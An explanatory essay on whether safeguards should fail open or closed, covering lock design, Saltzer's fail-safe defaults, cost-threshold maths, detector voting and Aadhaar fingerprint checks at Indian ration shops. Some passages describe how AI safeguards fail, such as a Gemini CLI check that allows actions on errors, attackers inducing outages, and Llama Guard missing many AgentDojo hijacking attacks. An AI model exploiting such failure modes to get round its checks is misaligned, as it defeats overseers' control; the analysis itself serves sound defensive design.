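# Whether AI safeguards should fail closed or fail open

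## What does it mean for a safeguard to fail open or fail closed?

A safeguard is a check that a request or action has to pass before it takes effect, such as a door lock, a password prompt, a fingerprint reader or a filter around an AI model. A safeguard fails closed if it blocks requests and actions when it breaks, and fails open if it lets them through.

*Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes two kinds of electric lock that an office door with a card reader might have. A "fail safe" lock needs power to stay locked, so the door can be opened during a power cut. A "fail secure" lock needs power to unlock, so the door stays locked from the outside.

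Most fail-secure locks don't trap people in a fire. *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), from the door hardware website iDigHardware, explains that the labels usually describe only the outside of the door, and that most products let people leave freely whichever label they carry. Some electric locks, such as electromagnetic locks, can hold people in, but model building codes typically require them to release on a fire alarm or a power failure. The same door can therefore have one default for people going in and the opposite default for people coming out.

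Whether a lock should fail locked or unlocked therefore depends on whom or what it should protect. NIH requires fail-secure locks on doors to hazardous areas, including biocontainment laboratories, provided that people can still get out. Staying locked protects passers-by who might otherwise wander in. In a stairwell, however, people fleeing down the stairs may find the way blocked and need to get back onto a floor. The codes require hardware that unlocks on those doors, according to iDigHardware.

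The term "fail-safe" became more confusing when computer security adopted it. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives it two definitions. The first is a synonym for "fail-secure", meaning that the system stays secure when it breaks, even if something else suffers damage. The second is that the system protects specified data, property or life, even if that means a security breach. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells people writing internet documents not to use the term without defining it. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, defines it as a synonym for "fail-closed", meaning that the system rejects every request when a component crashes, which a locksmith would call "fail secure".

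A safeguard fails closed if the system blocks whatever was being checked when the safeguard breaks or cannot reach a verdict, and it fails open if the system allows it. The default is what the system does when it has no valid verdict.

### No verdict, a wrong verdict and a doubtful one

People use "the safeguard failed" for several quite different events, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

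In an outage, the safeguard returns no verdict. This happened on November 18, 2025, at Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. An automatic update produced a file that the software for its bot-detection classifier could not read, and the software crashed and dropped the traffic instead of letting it through. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, concedes that the network should have let the traffic pass. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because visitors were blocked by the default of dropping traffic, not by being mistaken for bots.

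A safeguard can also have a fallback other than failing open or closed. According to a 2026 follow-up to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company's system now first falls back on the last settings known to work, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service for that product. The bot classifier now fails open.

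Other designers disagree about what to do when a checker does not respond. Check Point's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure*, a manual page for a firewall that protects websites, sets a limit of three seconds. If no verdict of benign or malicious arrives by then, the request passes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that inspects programmers' prompts to AI coding agents to keep confidential data from leaking. The filter blocks a prompt if it gets no reply within ten seconds, hits a network error, or receives a reply it cannot parse. The paper's reason is that a missed leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". This comparison of harms may well be right for this filter, but it would not apply to an online shop that stopped taking orders whenever its firewall was slow.

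A safeguard can fail open even when parts of its code appear to make it fail closed. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent programs handle replies from language models, describes an optional check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Before the agent acts, the check sends a model the proposed action and a security policy, and the model can approve the action, reject it or refer it to the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". Five of the six exit paths in its code allow the action. Two later guards would block the action if a checker reported an error, but they never receive one because the first check has already converted the failure into an ordinary approval.

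A safeguard can also run as designed and still be wrong. It can block something legitimate (a wrongful block, or false positive) or let through something it exists to stop (a miss, or false negative). The default doesn't affect either error, because the safeguard returned a verdict and the system acted on it. The relevant setting is the threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which the safeguard blocks.

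Suppose a filter estimates a 30% chance that a message is part of an attack. It will block the message if its threshold is 20% and let it through if its threshold is 50%. The lower threshold causes a wrongful block if the sender is a student doing homework, and the higher one causes a miss if the sender is an attacker. *Countermind* describes this tradeoff for its own settings, which block legitimate users when they are too aggressive and let sophisticated attacks through when they are too lenient. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, while a better estimate can reduce both. For a given estimate, the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrongful block does compared with a miss.

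In the remaining cases, the safeguard works but returns an estimate too weak to settle anything, as ChatGPT's age check sometimes does. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day when its owner is active. When OpenAI is not confident about the owner's age or has incomplete information, it applies the "safer experience", which has less sexual and violent content, for example. This will restrict some adults, so they can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists government ID as another way to verify age but notes that verification is not available on every account.

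A rule like this can do things that a plain block cannot. The account keeps working, the user loses only part of the service, and more evidence can reverse the decision. Other systems pass the doubtful case to a person. If nobody has written such a rule, the doubtful case ends up wherever the threshold or the default happens to put it. (OpenAI writes that it "defaults" to the safer experience, which shows how easily the vocabulary runs together.)

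These choices are independent. A bot filter with a low threshold might block many visitors while it is running but let everyone through when it crashes. Someone who demands that a system "fail closed" could want it to block access during outages, use a lower threshold, or treat doubtful cases with suspicion, so it is worth asking which.

### The principle of "fail-safe defaults"

The classic argument for refusing by default comes from Multics, a shared computer system at MIT. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, listed five design principles, the first of which was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. Everyone starts without access, and the system identifies the conditions for granting it. In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder revised the passage for *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the principle "fail-safe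 defaults" and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Here "fail-safe" means that the system refuses access, the opposite of what it means for a door lock. More than four decades later, Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the passage in slides for a university course on computer security.

In Multics, each stored file carried a list of the users who could open it. When someone asked for the file, the system compared that person's identifier with the list and refused access if there was no match. If whoever keeps the list forgets to add Jones, who needs the file, the system refuses access and Jones presumably complains. Suppose instead that the list names the people who must stay out, and its keeper forgets Smith. Smith can then open the file, nothing looks wrong, and the gap can remain indefinitely.

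Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Mistakes in a permission-based system tend to produce refusals.
2. People notice refusals quickly.
3. A mistake that people notice quickly is a safe one.

Therefore, mistakes in a permission-based system tend to be safe.

Premise 1 is nearly a matter of logic, because a missing entry can only withhold access. There are exceptions to the premise, such as a Multics list, where an asterisk could mean "anyone" and a stray one would have given many people access. But the premise describes only a tendency, which seems real.

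Premise 2 is an empirical claim, more about people than computers, and Saltzer states it without evidence. It is easy to believe for a researcher at a terminal whose colleagues could fix the list. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on who is refused and whether anyone who can correct the refusal hears about it.

Premise 3 is my reconstruction's weakest joint.

Saltzer never states this premise separately, but combines it with premise 2 by calling a refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". Detection helps only if somebody then fixes the mistake and the refusal does little harm in the meantime. For example, a researcher locked out of a file for an afternoon can usually wait.

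Saltzer gives a second reason, which does not depend on anyone noticing anything. The designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, and it is better to deny access to those by default. This assumes that carelessly granting access does more harm than carelessly refusing it, which is plausible for private files but less obvious for other things a computer might control.

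Multics itself broke the rule by allowing a list entry that shut out one user, such as Smith, while admitting everyone else on a project. Saltzer acknowledges this in a footnote and explains that the alternative, listing every other member, was clumsy.

The principle concerns rules that someone forgot to write. It does not directly address a checker that has crashed, though later writers have extended it to that case. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "failing open" as a weakness and cites Saltzer and Schroeder. It defines the weakness as a design that makes a product respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other options. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. By that definition, Cloudflare's repair to its bot classifier introduced a weakness. But the definition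 covers only security, not the effect on visitors who would otherwise have seen error pages.

### A ration shop, a chat model and an AI agent

In India, households with a ration card collect cheap or free grain from licensed shops. At many of these shops, a machine compares the customer's fingerprint with the record linked to their Aadhaar number, India's biometric national identity number. The safeguard checks that the customer belongs to the household on the card. Blocking means the person goes home without grain, at least for that day. Allowing means the dealer hands over grain without a fingerprint match, so someone could collect another household's ration, or a dealer could record a sale that never took place. The check can fail through an outage, such as a dead network connection, or through a wrongful block, such as when a worn fingertip doesn't match its owner's record.

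Safeguards on a chat model check the user's message, the model's answer, or both. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they may add a separate classifier that can stop the exchange. When a safeguard blocks an exchange, the user gets a refusal or an answer that breaks off. Otherwise, they get the answer, whatever they plan to do with it. The classifier can have an outage while the model keeps running, so developers need to choose whether exchanges are blocked or allowed during one. Trained refusals are part of the model and can't go down separately, so their errors are mostly refusing requests the model should answer or answering ones it should refuse.

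An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. An agent's safeguard checks a proposed action before it runs. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a rule-based guard that passes the action, blocks it, or sends it back with a correction, such as the name of a missing field. The agent can retry up to a set limit, after which the guard blocks the action permanently and alerts a person. Developers can also set tripwires, which are conditions that automatically pause or stop the whole agent. Blocking an action may leave the job half finished. If the guard allows the action, it may run with nobody watching and do something that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or deleting a file that may not be recoverable.

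## How can the costs of the two errors be compared?

Suppose a safeguard estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. Let B be the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and L the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

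pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the safeguard should block many requests that are almost certainly legitimate.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this standard result from four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the shorter form used here. The costs need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Only the ratio of the two errors' costs matters, so it is enough to decide how many wrongful blocks would be as bad as one miss.

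Elkan's example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment shows what belongs in B and L. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. B is how much worse off the bank is if it refuses a legitimate payment instead of approving it, so it includes both the $20 and the lost 2%. L is how much worse off the bank is if it approves a fraudulent payment instead of refusing it, so it includes both the stolen amount and the forgone $20. For a $50 payment, B is $21 and L is $70, and the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 23%. For a $1,000 payment, B is $40 and L is $1,020, and the threshold falls to about 4%, so the bank should refuse even if the payment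 is 95% likely to be legitimate.

The formula needs real probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks requests by how suspicious they are is not enough. The probabilities must also be accurate for the messages the filter sees in service. Suppose half the messages used to train a filter are harmful, and the filter gives a particular message a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful in service, Elkan's correction for the changed base rate reduces those odds to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, this probability is just below the threshold for blocking, so the message should go through. The correction assumes that harmful messages are rarer in service but otherwise resemble those in training, and attackers have a strong incentive to send harmful messages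 that look different.

### Choosing a default for an outage

In an outage there is no estimate for the individual request, but whoever sets the default may have some idea of the share of requests that are harmful. Call that share q. Failing open costs qL per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − q)B. The safeguard should fail closed when

qL > (1 − q)B.

This is the threshold rule again, with q in place of p.

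Suppose letting a harmful request through (L) is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (B), and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. The expected loss per request is then 0.1B if the safeguard fails open and almost exactly B if it fails closed, about ten times as much. With the same values, a working filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. It can therefore be right to use a very strict filter and still let everything through when it crashes, because a request the filter hasn't assessed has only a 0.01% chance of being harmful.

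In this formula, q is the share of requests during an outage that are harmful. If outages happen at random, q is the same as the ordinary share. If an attacker can cause an outage, q may be much higher. Suppose it rises to 1 in 500. The expected loss per request is then 2B for failing open and still about B for failing closed, so the safeguard should fail closed. The two losses are equal when q is 1 in 1,001.

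### An attacker who causes the outage

Web browsers faced this problem for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke, for example if someone may have stolen the site's secret key. A browser can ask the issuer whether a certificate is still good, but sometimes it gets no answer. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, calls rejecting the certificate in that case "hard-fail" and accepting it "soft-fail" in *No, don't enable revocation checking*, a 2014 post on the blog ImperialViolet. Browsers used soft-fail, partly because harmless failures were common. For instance, a hotel's wireless network might block the query until the guest had logged in.

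To use a stolen key, however, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, which usually means they can also block the query. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

Invented numbers show how much this can change q. Suppose 1 connection in 10,000 is an attack, the query fails by accident on 1 honest connection in 1,000, and attackers make it fail every time. Then q, the share of unanswered connections that are attacks, is about 1 in 11. With L = 1,000B, the expected loss per unanswered connection is about 91B from accepting and about 0.9B from rejecting. Someone who used the overall attack rate of 1 in 10,000 instead would have accepted these connections.

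Even so, Langley rejected hard-fail too. If every browser refused certificates it could not check, anyone who knocked out an issuer's server would also knock out the many websites that depended on it, so attackers would start targeting those servers. Attackers can gain from an outage under either default, by getting through when the system fails open or by blocking everyone else when it fails closed. The default can therefore change how many outages there are and how long they last, which a comparison of costs per request leaves out. The total cost of each default is its cost per request multiplied by the number of requests affected by the outages that occur under it.

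Soft-fail has some value in the exception Langley describes, a signed program that arrives by email. The attacker can no longer just send the email, but must also intercept the victim's queries, which is much harder. So it matters whether anyone able to carry out the attack can already cause the outage.

Browser makers eventually found a better option than depending on a live answer. Chrome began sending browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance, so an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one query during the attack. Mozilla's *CRLite* estimates that recent versions of Chrome's list cover only about 1% of all revocations. The paper also describes how Firefox now stores a compressed list of all the revocations in public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours. According to *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, Mozilla's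 developers had wanted Firefox to hard-fail as far as possible. With a local list, Firefox has to choose between failing open and failing closed much less often.

### Combining several detectors

A second or third detector can reduce both errors. Factories and oil platforms use extra sensors this way to shut down equipment when, say, the pressure is too high. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the common arrangements: one sensor; two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown; two sensors that must agree; and three sensors, any two of which must agree.

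Suppose each detector misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, and that their errors are independent. If either of two detectors can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But the pair blocks a legitimate request whenever at least one flags it, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Requiring both to flag a request before blocking it swaps these two error rates. With three detectors and a majority vote, either kind of error occurs only when at least two detectors are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%.

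The last two columns below give the average cost per request when L = 1,000B, at the two values of q used earlier.

| Who must fire to block | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Cost, q = 1 in 10,000 | Cost, q = 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, allow everything | 100% | 0% | 0.100B | 2.00B |
| One detector | 5% | 5% | 0.055B | 0.15B |
| Any one of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 0.098B | 0.10B |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.012B | 0.20B |
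| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.008B | 0.02B |

When harm is rare, the arrangement with the fewest misses is barely better than having no detector. When harm is common, it beats both the single detector and the pair that must agree. Two of three does best in both columns, although the table ignores the price of the third detector. (For an agent, even a small rate of wrongful blocks can add up over a long task.)

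Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives a general rule for how many detectors must fail to cause each error. If a system shuts down when at least k of its n detectors fire, then n − k + 1 detectors must fail to fire to prevent a needed shutdown, and k must fire falsely to cause an unneeded one. In a two-of-three system both numbers are two, so one broken detector can't cause either error.

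Engineers don't always give the two errors equal attention. The industrial standard IEC 61511 requires a stated rate of false shutdowns, but Ye (2020) complains in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers are often preoccupied with the chance of a missed shutdown. False shutdowns interrupt production and make operators trust the system less. A false activation can also be dangerous, and Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that goes off while someone is driving.

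Voting systems also need a default for broken detectors. Schepers, Schwarzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Gem of IEC 61508*, built a prototype smoke detector with two channels that test themselves before each reading. If both are working, the alarm sounds only when both sense smoke. If one finds a fault in itself, it drops out, a light blinks, and the other channel decides alone. The general design behind the prototype goes to its safe state if both channels are faulty, or if they disagree and the tests can't tell which is wrong. This gives the safeguard a usable verdict in many cases where a simpler one would have fallen back on its default. It only works for faults that a self-test can find, and a temperature sensor that reads ten degrees low may still pass a self-test.

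### Detectors that make the same mistakes

The table depends heavily on the assumption that detectors fail independently. To model failures that aren't independent, engineers usually assume that some fraction of failures comes from a shared cause, such as a maintenance error or corrosion, that disables all the detectors at once. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, analyzes a shutdown system with three sensors and two valves. Assuming that 5% of sensor failures and 10% of valve failures have a shared cause roughly triples the probability that the system fails when needed, from about 0.075% to 0.22%.

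Shared failures may be more common in real equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested treating 15% of gas and fire detector failures as shared, up from 7% in the industry's data handbook. If 15% of the misses in the table were shared, the pair in which either detector can block would miss about 0.9% of harmful requests, nearly four times the rate for independent detectors.

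AI filters have more ways to share errors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different developers can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so a model checking a robot may fail along with the model that controls it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

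Kim and colleagues' 60% figure can't go straight into the table because it measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. A filter that either blocks or allows a request has only one wrong answer to choose, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. The relevant figure for filters is how often the second misses a request that the first has missed. If that happens half the time, two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests will both miss 2.5%, ten times the figure for independent filters. If each filter also wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and these errors overlap to the same degree, the pair wrongly blocks 7.5%. Adding the second filter therefore halves the misses but increases wrongful blocks by half.

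Majority voting can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, and models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the gap may also come from weaker models outvoting the best one. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Verga and colleagues in which a jury of smaller models from different families beat one large judge on several benchmarks.

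How often each pair of filters errs together doesn't determine how well a larger group will do. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an earlier proof that pairwise correlations don't reveal how often all the judges are wrong at once. For example, three filters might each miss 5% of harmful requests, with each pair jointly missing 2.5%. If every request that gets past two filters also gets past the third, a two-of-three vote misses 2.5%. If no request gets past all three, each pair misses a different 2.5%, so the vote misses 7.5%, which is worse than one filter.

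Watching for disagreement won't reveal the worst errors either. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), shared errors that are consistent with one another leave no contradiction to detect. Finding them requires testing with requests whose correct verdict is known from another source.

Combining checks that work in different ways should help. Under a checklist in Lundteigen's text, designers get credit for using different physical principles, such as a mechanical and a magnetic sensor on the same guard door. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to have a model read outgoing emails and also to check the recipients against a fixed list of permitted ones. Buying models from several companies looks less promising. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found only modest diversity among models from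 20 providers.

Even a single AI filter can do much worse than the 5% in the table. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which missed 15% of one set of policy violations and wrongly blocked 9% of legitimate cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use planted text to hijack an AI agent, the classifier missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. With L = 1,000B and 1 harmful request in 10,000, using the filter would cost 0.105B per request at the first set of error rates and 0.146B at the second, compared with 0.1B for having no filter. At 1 harmful request in 500, the filter would be well worth having on either set, since allowing everything would cost 2B per request.

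### Limits of the calculation

The hardest number to estimate is often q, the share of requests that are harmful. Nobody counts harmful requests during an outage, and even a working filter counts them poorly. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and misses 5% of harmful ones will flag 5.01% of all requests if 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and 5.18% if 1 in 500 is. Misjudging the false-alarm rate by 0.2 percentage points would hide that difference, even though the two cases call for opposite defaults. But the choice depends only on whether q is above or below B/(B + L), so a rough estimate is enough if every plausible value is on the same side.

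L is hard to estimate when most misses do little harm and a very few are catastrophic. If a typical miss does 10B of harm but 1 in 10,000 does 10 million B, the average is about 1,010B, nearly all of it from the rare case. An operator who has recorded 1,000 misses has a 90% chance of having seen no catastrophe, in which case they would estimate L at 10B and set the threshold at 9% instead of 0.1%. More data helps, but slowly. Lundteigen notes that for industrial systems that rarely have to act, it is difficult to collect enough evidence to support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Treating L as unlimited doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold then falls to zero and the safeguard has to block everything.

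The harm from each error can also change during an outage. A person who can't get medicine may lose very little in the first hour but be in danger after three days. With L = 1,000B and q = 1 in 500, failing closed does less expected harm at first, but only until the harm from each wrongful block has roughly doubled. It might therefore be sensible to block requests for a fixed time and then allow them. However, attackers may hear about the outage in the meantime, which would raise q and favor blocking for longer.

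The cost of a wrongful block (B) and the cost of a miss (L) often fall on different people. Suppose an operator bears the whole cost of a miss but only a tenth of the cost of a wrongful block, and its customers bear the rest. If 1 request in 5,000 is harmful, failing open costs 0.2B per request and failing closed costs about B. The operator would bear all of the 0.2B but only 0.1B of the cost of failing closed, so it saves money by failing closed even though the total cost is higher. Counting the customers' losses in full would correct this, although some people object to adding up different people's losses at all.

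## What happened when Indian ration shops began to require fingerprint checks?

India's ration shops belong to the Public Distribution System, which covers about 800 million people and lets each household buy a fixed amount of grain every month. Some of the grain never reaches these households because people steal it from warehouses and trucks or dealers sell it elsewhere. The value of this lost grain is called leakage. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) cites an estimate that 44% of the grain meant for Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, leaked in 2011–12.

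*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an article by Drèze and two colleagues, reports that by early 2017 leakage had fallen to about 20% in the parts of Jharkhand that did not yet have fingerprint machines. Leakage took two main forms. A dealer might give a customer 15 kg of rice instead of the 20 kg she was owed and keep the rest, or give her nothing and record a sale that never happened. A fingerprint check can help with invented sales, because the dealer needs the customer's finger to record one, but it does little about short rations, because the dealer can still give her only 15 kg after her finger has matched.

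### How the check worked

Before the machines arrived, a member of the household had to bring the ration card to one particular shop. Neighbors sometimes collected the grain instead, and some dealers kept their customers' cards. Dealers recorded sales on the card and in a ledger, but officials rarely audited either.

In August 2016 the state began giving dealers a machine with a fingerprint scanner. In most shops, buying grain then took these steps:

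1. Beforehand, at least one member of the household gets an Aadhaar number and links it to the ration card, at a special camp or a local government office. This linking is called seeding.
2. At the shop, the dealer types in the number of the ration card. The machine lists the members of the household whose Aadhaar numbers are linked to it.
3. The dealer selects the person who has come. That person puts a finger on the scanner, and the machine sends the print to the central Aadhaar database for comparison.
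4. If three scans in a row fail, the person can ask for a one-time password by text message.
5. Once the print or the password is accepted, the machine shows how much the household may buy, and the dealer enters the sale.

The amount in the last step includes anything the household did not collect the month before, but older rations lapse. Someone turned away in March could still get the March ration in April, but not in May. A single wrongful block is therefore partly reversible, although the household has to find other food in the meantime.

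Muralidharan and colleagues report that 81% of shops had online machines, which needed a live response from the database and so failed closed. Another 15% had offline machines, which stored the fingerprint and the details of the sale for the dealer to upload later from somewhere with a connection. Nobody checked the print before the grain left the shop, so a stranger's fingerprint would have been discovered only afterwards, if at all. The remaining 4% had partly online machines, which checked the print when they had a connection and otherwise switched to offline mode, so in an outage they failed open but kept a record.

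The state assigned each shop a mode based on its connectivity, and dealers could not change it. This prevented them from switching to offline mode to skip the live check. At a partly online shop, though, a dealer might still have skipped the check by losing the signal.

### Ways to be turned away

An online machine could send an eligible person home for several reasons, and they need different remedies.

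| What goes wrong | What happens at an online shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No linked Aadhaar number | The person's name is not on the machine's list | Linking the number at a camp or government office |
| Fingerprint mismatch | Three failed scans, then the password | A cleaner scan, a better finger, or another linked member of the household |
| No network | No comparison, so no sale | Offline mode, or coming back later |
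| No phone for the password | No second chance after a mismatch | A way to prove identity that needs neither finger nor phone |

A missing link is the same mistake as leaving Jones off the list in Saltzer's argument for refusing by default. In Jharkhand the person refused also noticed at once, but complained to a dealer who had no part in seeding and could not fix the mistake. Formal complaint channels existed, but people rarely used them and generally thought they were ineffective.

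Official figures for seeding also make the problem look smaller than it was. A card counted as seeded if one member of the household had linked a number. If only a grandmother had linked hers and she fell ill, nobody else in the house could give a fingerprint the machine would accept.

The one-time password was meant as a backup for people whose fingerprints failed. It required a mobile phone, and rural Jharkhand had 40 telephone connections per 100 people in October 2017, the lowest figure among 19 major states. A lack of signal could also stop both methods from working. A shop with no signal could not send a fingerprint to the database, and a customer's phone in the same shop would often have had trouble receiving a text.

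r.i.c.e.'s *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, a research group's summary of an article on the state's digital records, puts the difficulty in terms of how many things have to work at the same moment: the machine, the scanner, the internet connection and the remote servers. Suppose each of the four works 97% of the time and they fail independently. All four are then working only about 89% of the time.

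Besides the Aadhaar database, the shops rely on a remote server run by each state, which holds the state's ration card records and logs every sale. Singh and Chhatre (2018), in *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi*, examined the records for March 2018, when shops ran checks on about 1.55 million cards. Among requests that succeeded, Aadhaar's service answered over 97% within two seconds, but the state's server was often unreachable, especially on busy days.

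People in Delhi tend to collect their rations in the first half of the month, so a server that fails under heavy load goes down when the most people are waiting. Downtime of 2% of the month's opening hours could easily affect far more than 2% of customers. Hours alone will therefore understate the harm, and anyone choosing a default for outages needs to count the people affected.

### How often fingerprints failed

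Nobody seems to have kept a usable national count of authentication failures. When asked in parliament for failures by state, month and scheme, India's technology minister replied that the Aadhaar authority did not keep those figures and was not legally required to, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Authentication Failures for Aadhaar Identity Verification* (2018). Better figures come from individual states.

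The most useful figures are from Andhra Pradesh, in the south. Singh and Chhatre (2019), in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, looked at fingerprint checks on 3.77 million ration cards between December 1 and 16, 2017. The check failed for 94,030 cards, or 2.5%. Fingerprint mismatches caused about 92% of these failures, and other causes included invalid Aadhaar numbers and missing biometric records. The failure rate varied by district, reaching 5.2% in YSR Kadapa and 5.1% in Vizianagaram.

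Of the cards that failed in December, 5,264 (5.6%) had also failed in November. If failures were random and November's failure rate was about the same as December's, only about 2.5% would have failed in both months. So most failures were one-off events, but the scanners probably had a persistent problem reading some households' fingerprints, and telling those households to come back the next day would help them little.

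The records don't show why a print failed to match. The finger or the scanner may have been dirty or worn, or the customer may have pressed badly, and the Aadhaar system's error messages did not clearly distinguish these causes. Singh and Chhatre suggest requiring everyone to go through a procedure that finds which finger gives their clearest print. That seems more promising than retrying the same finger, since whatever spoiled the first scan is likely to spoil the second.

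More attempts help some people. Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar* quotes a survey report that found 1.9% of people who passed the check in Andhra Pradesh, and 3% in Rajasthan, had needed more than three tries. In Jharkhand, these people would have reached the password step.

People who fail a check can still get their ration if the state gives dealers another way to hand over grain. According to the report that Moneylife quotes, failed checks excluded 1.2% of beneficiaries in Rajasthan. An early audit in Andhra Pradesh started instead with people who had gone without rations. Governance Now's *AP detects glitches in Aadhaar-linked PDS distribution* describes 790 interviews from 2015, in which 400 people reported exclusion. Fingerprint mismatches accounted for 290 of these cases, mismatched Aadhaar details for 93 and faulty machines for 17. The audit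 covered only a few places, but fingerprints were the main problem there too.

The cost rule can be applied to numbers like these. Suppose 3 in 100 attempted purchases are fraudulent, roughly Drèze's upper limit for fake cards in Jharkhand, and the fingerprint check fails for every fraudulent purchase and for 2.5% of honest ones. Then about 55% of failed checks are frauds, so the choice between blocking and allowing these purchases is close. Blocking does less harm if a stolen ration does more than about four fifths as much harm as one wrongly denied.

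During a network outage, the only evidence of fraud is the overall rate of 3%, so blocking does less harm than allowing only if a stolen ration is more than 32 times as harmful as a lost one. That seems very unlikely, because a lost ration is a household's food for the month. On these assumptions, there is a reasonable case for blocking after a fingerprint mismatch but almost none for blocking during an outage, unless dealers can cause outages at will. The partly online machines, which 4% of shops had, came closest to blocking after mismatches but not during outages.

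### The Jharkhand experiment

Early reports from Jharkhand were alarming. In *Aadhaar-based Biometric Authentication for PDS and Food Security*, Menon (2017) found that only 52% of card-holding households in Ranchi, the district around the state capital, managed to buy their ration in August 2016. Menon blamed the compulsory fingerprint check for much of this. But some households miss a month for other reasons, and we can't tell from one district's figure how many would have bought grain without the check.

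Muralidharan and colleagues could answer that question because they randomized the rollout. They left out Ranchi, where it had already begun, and six districts where another reform was under way. The remaining 17 districts had 15.1 million people in the ration system. The researchers drew 10 of these districts at random, containing 132 sub-districts with an average of 73 shops and 96,000 people each. Of these sub-districts, 87 were chosen at random to get the machines first (the "early areas") and 45 had to wait (the "late areas").

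The state largely kept to this. In the first three months of 2017, about 91% of dealers in the early areas used a machine for sales, compared with 6% in the late areas. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is therefore close to the full effect of the machines in a real government program, rather than in a small pilot.

To measure leakage, the researchers used government shipping records to see what went into the shops and repeated surveys of a panel of about 3,840 households to see what came out. They needed both because spending can fall either when dealers steal less or when people are denied benefits they are entitled to, which is called exclusion error. Government claims about the money saved by Aadhaar had often rested on spending alone. The researchers also filed their analysis plan before they received the follow-up survey, which made it harder to look for a convenient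 result afterwards.

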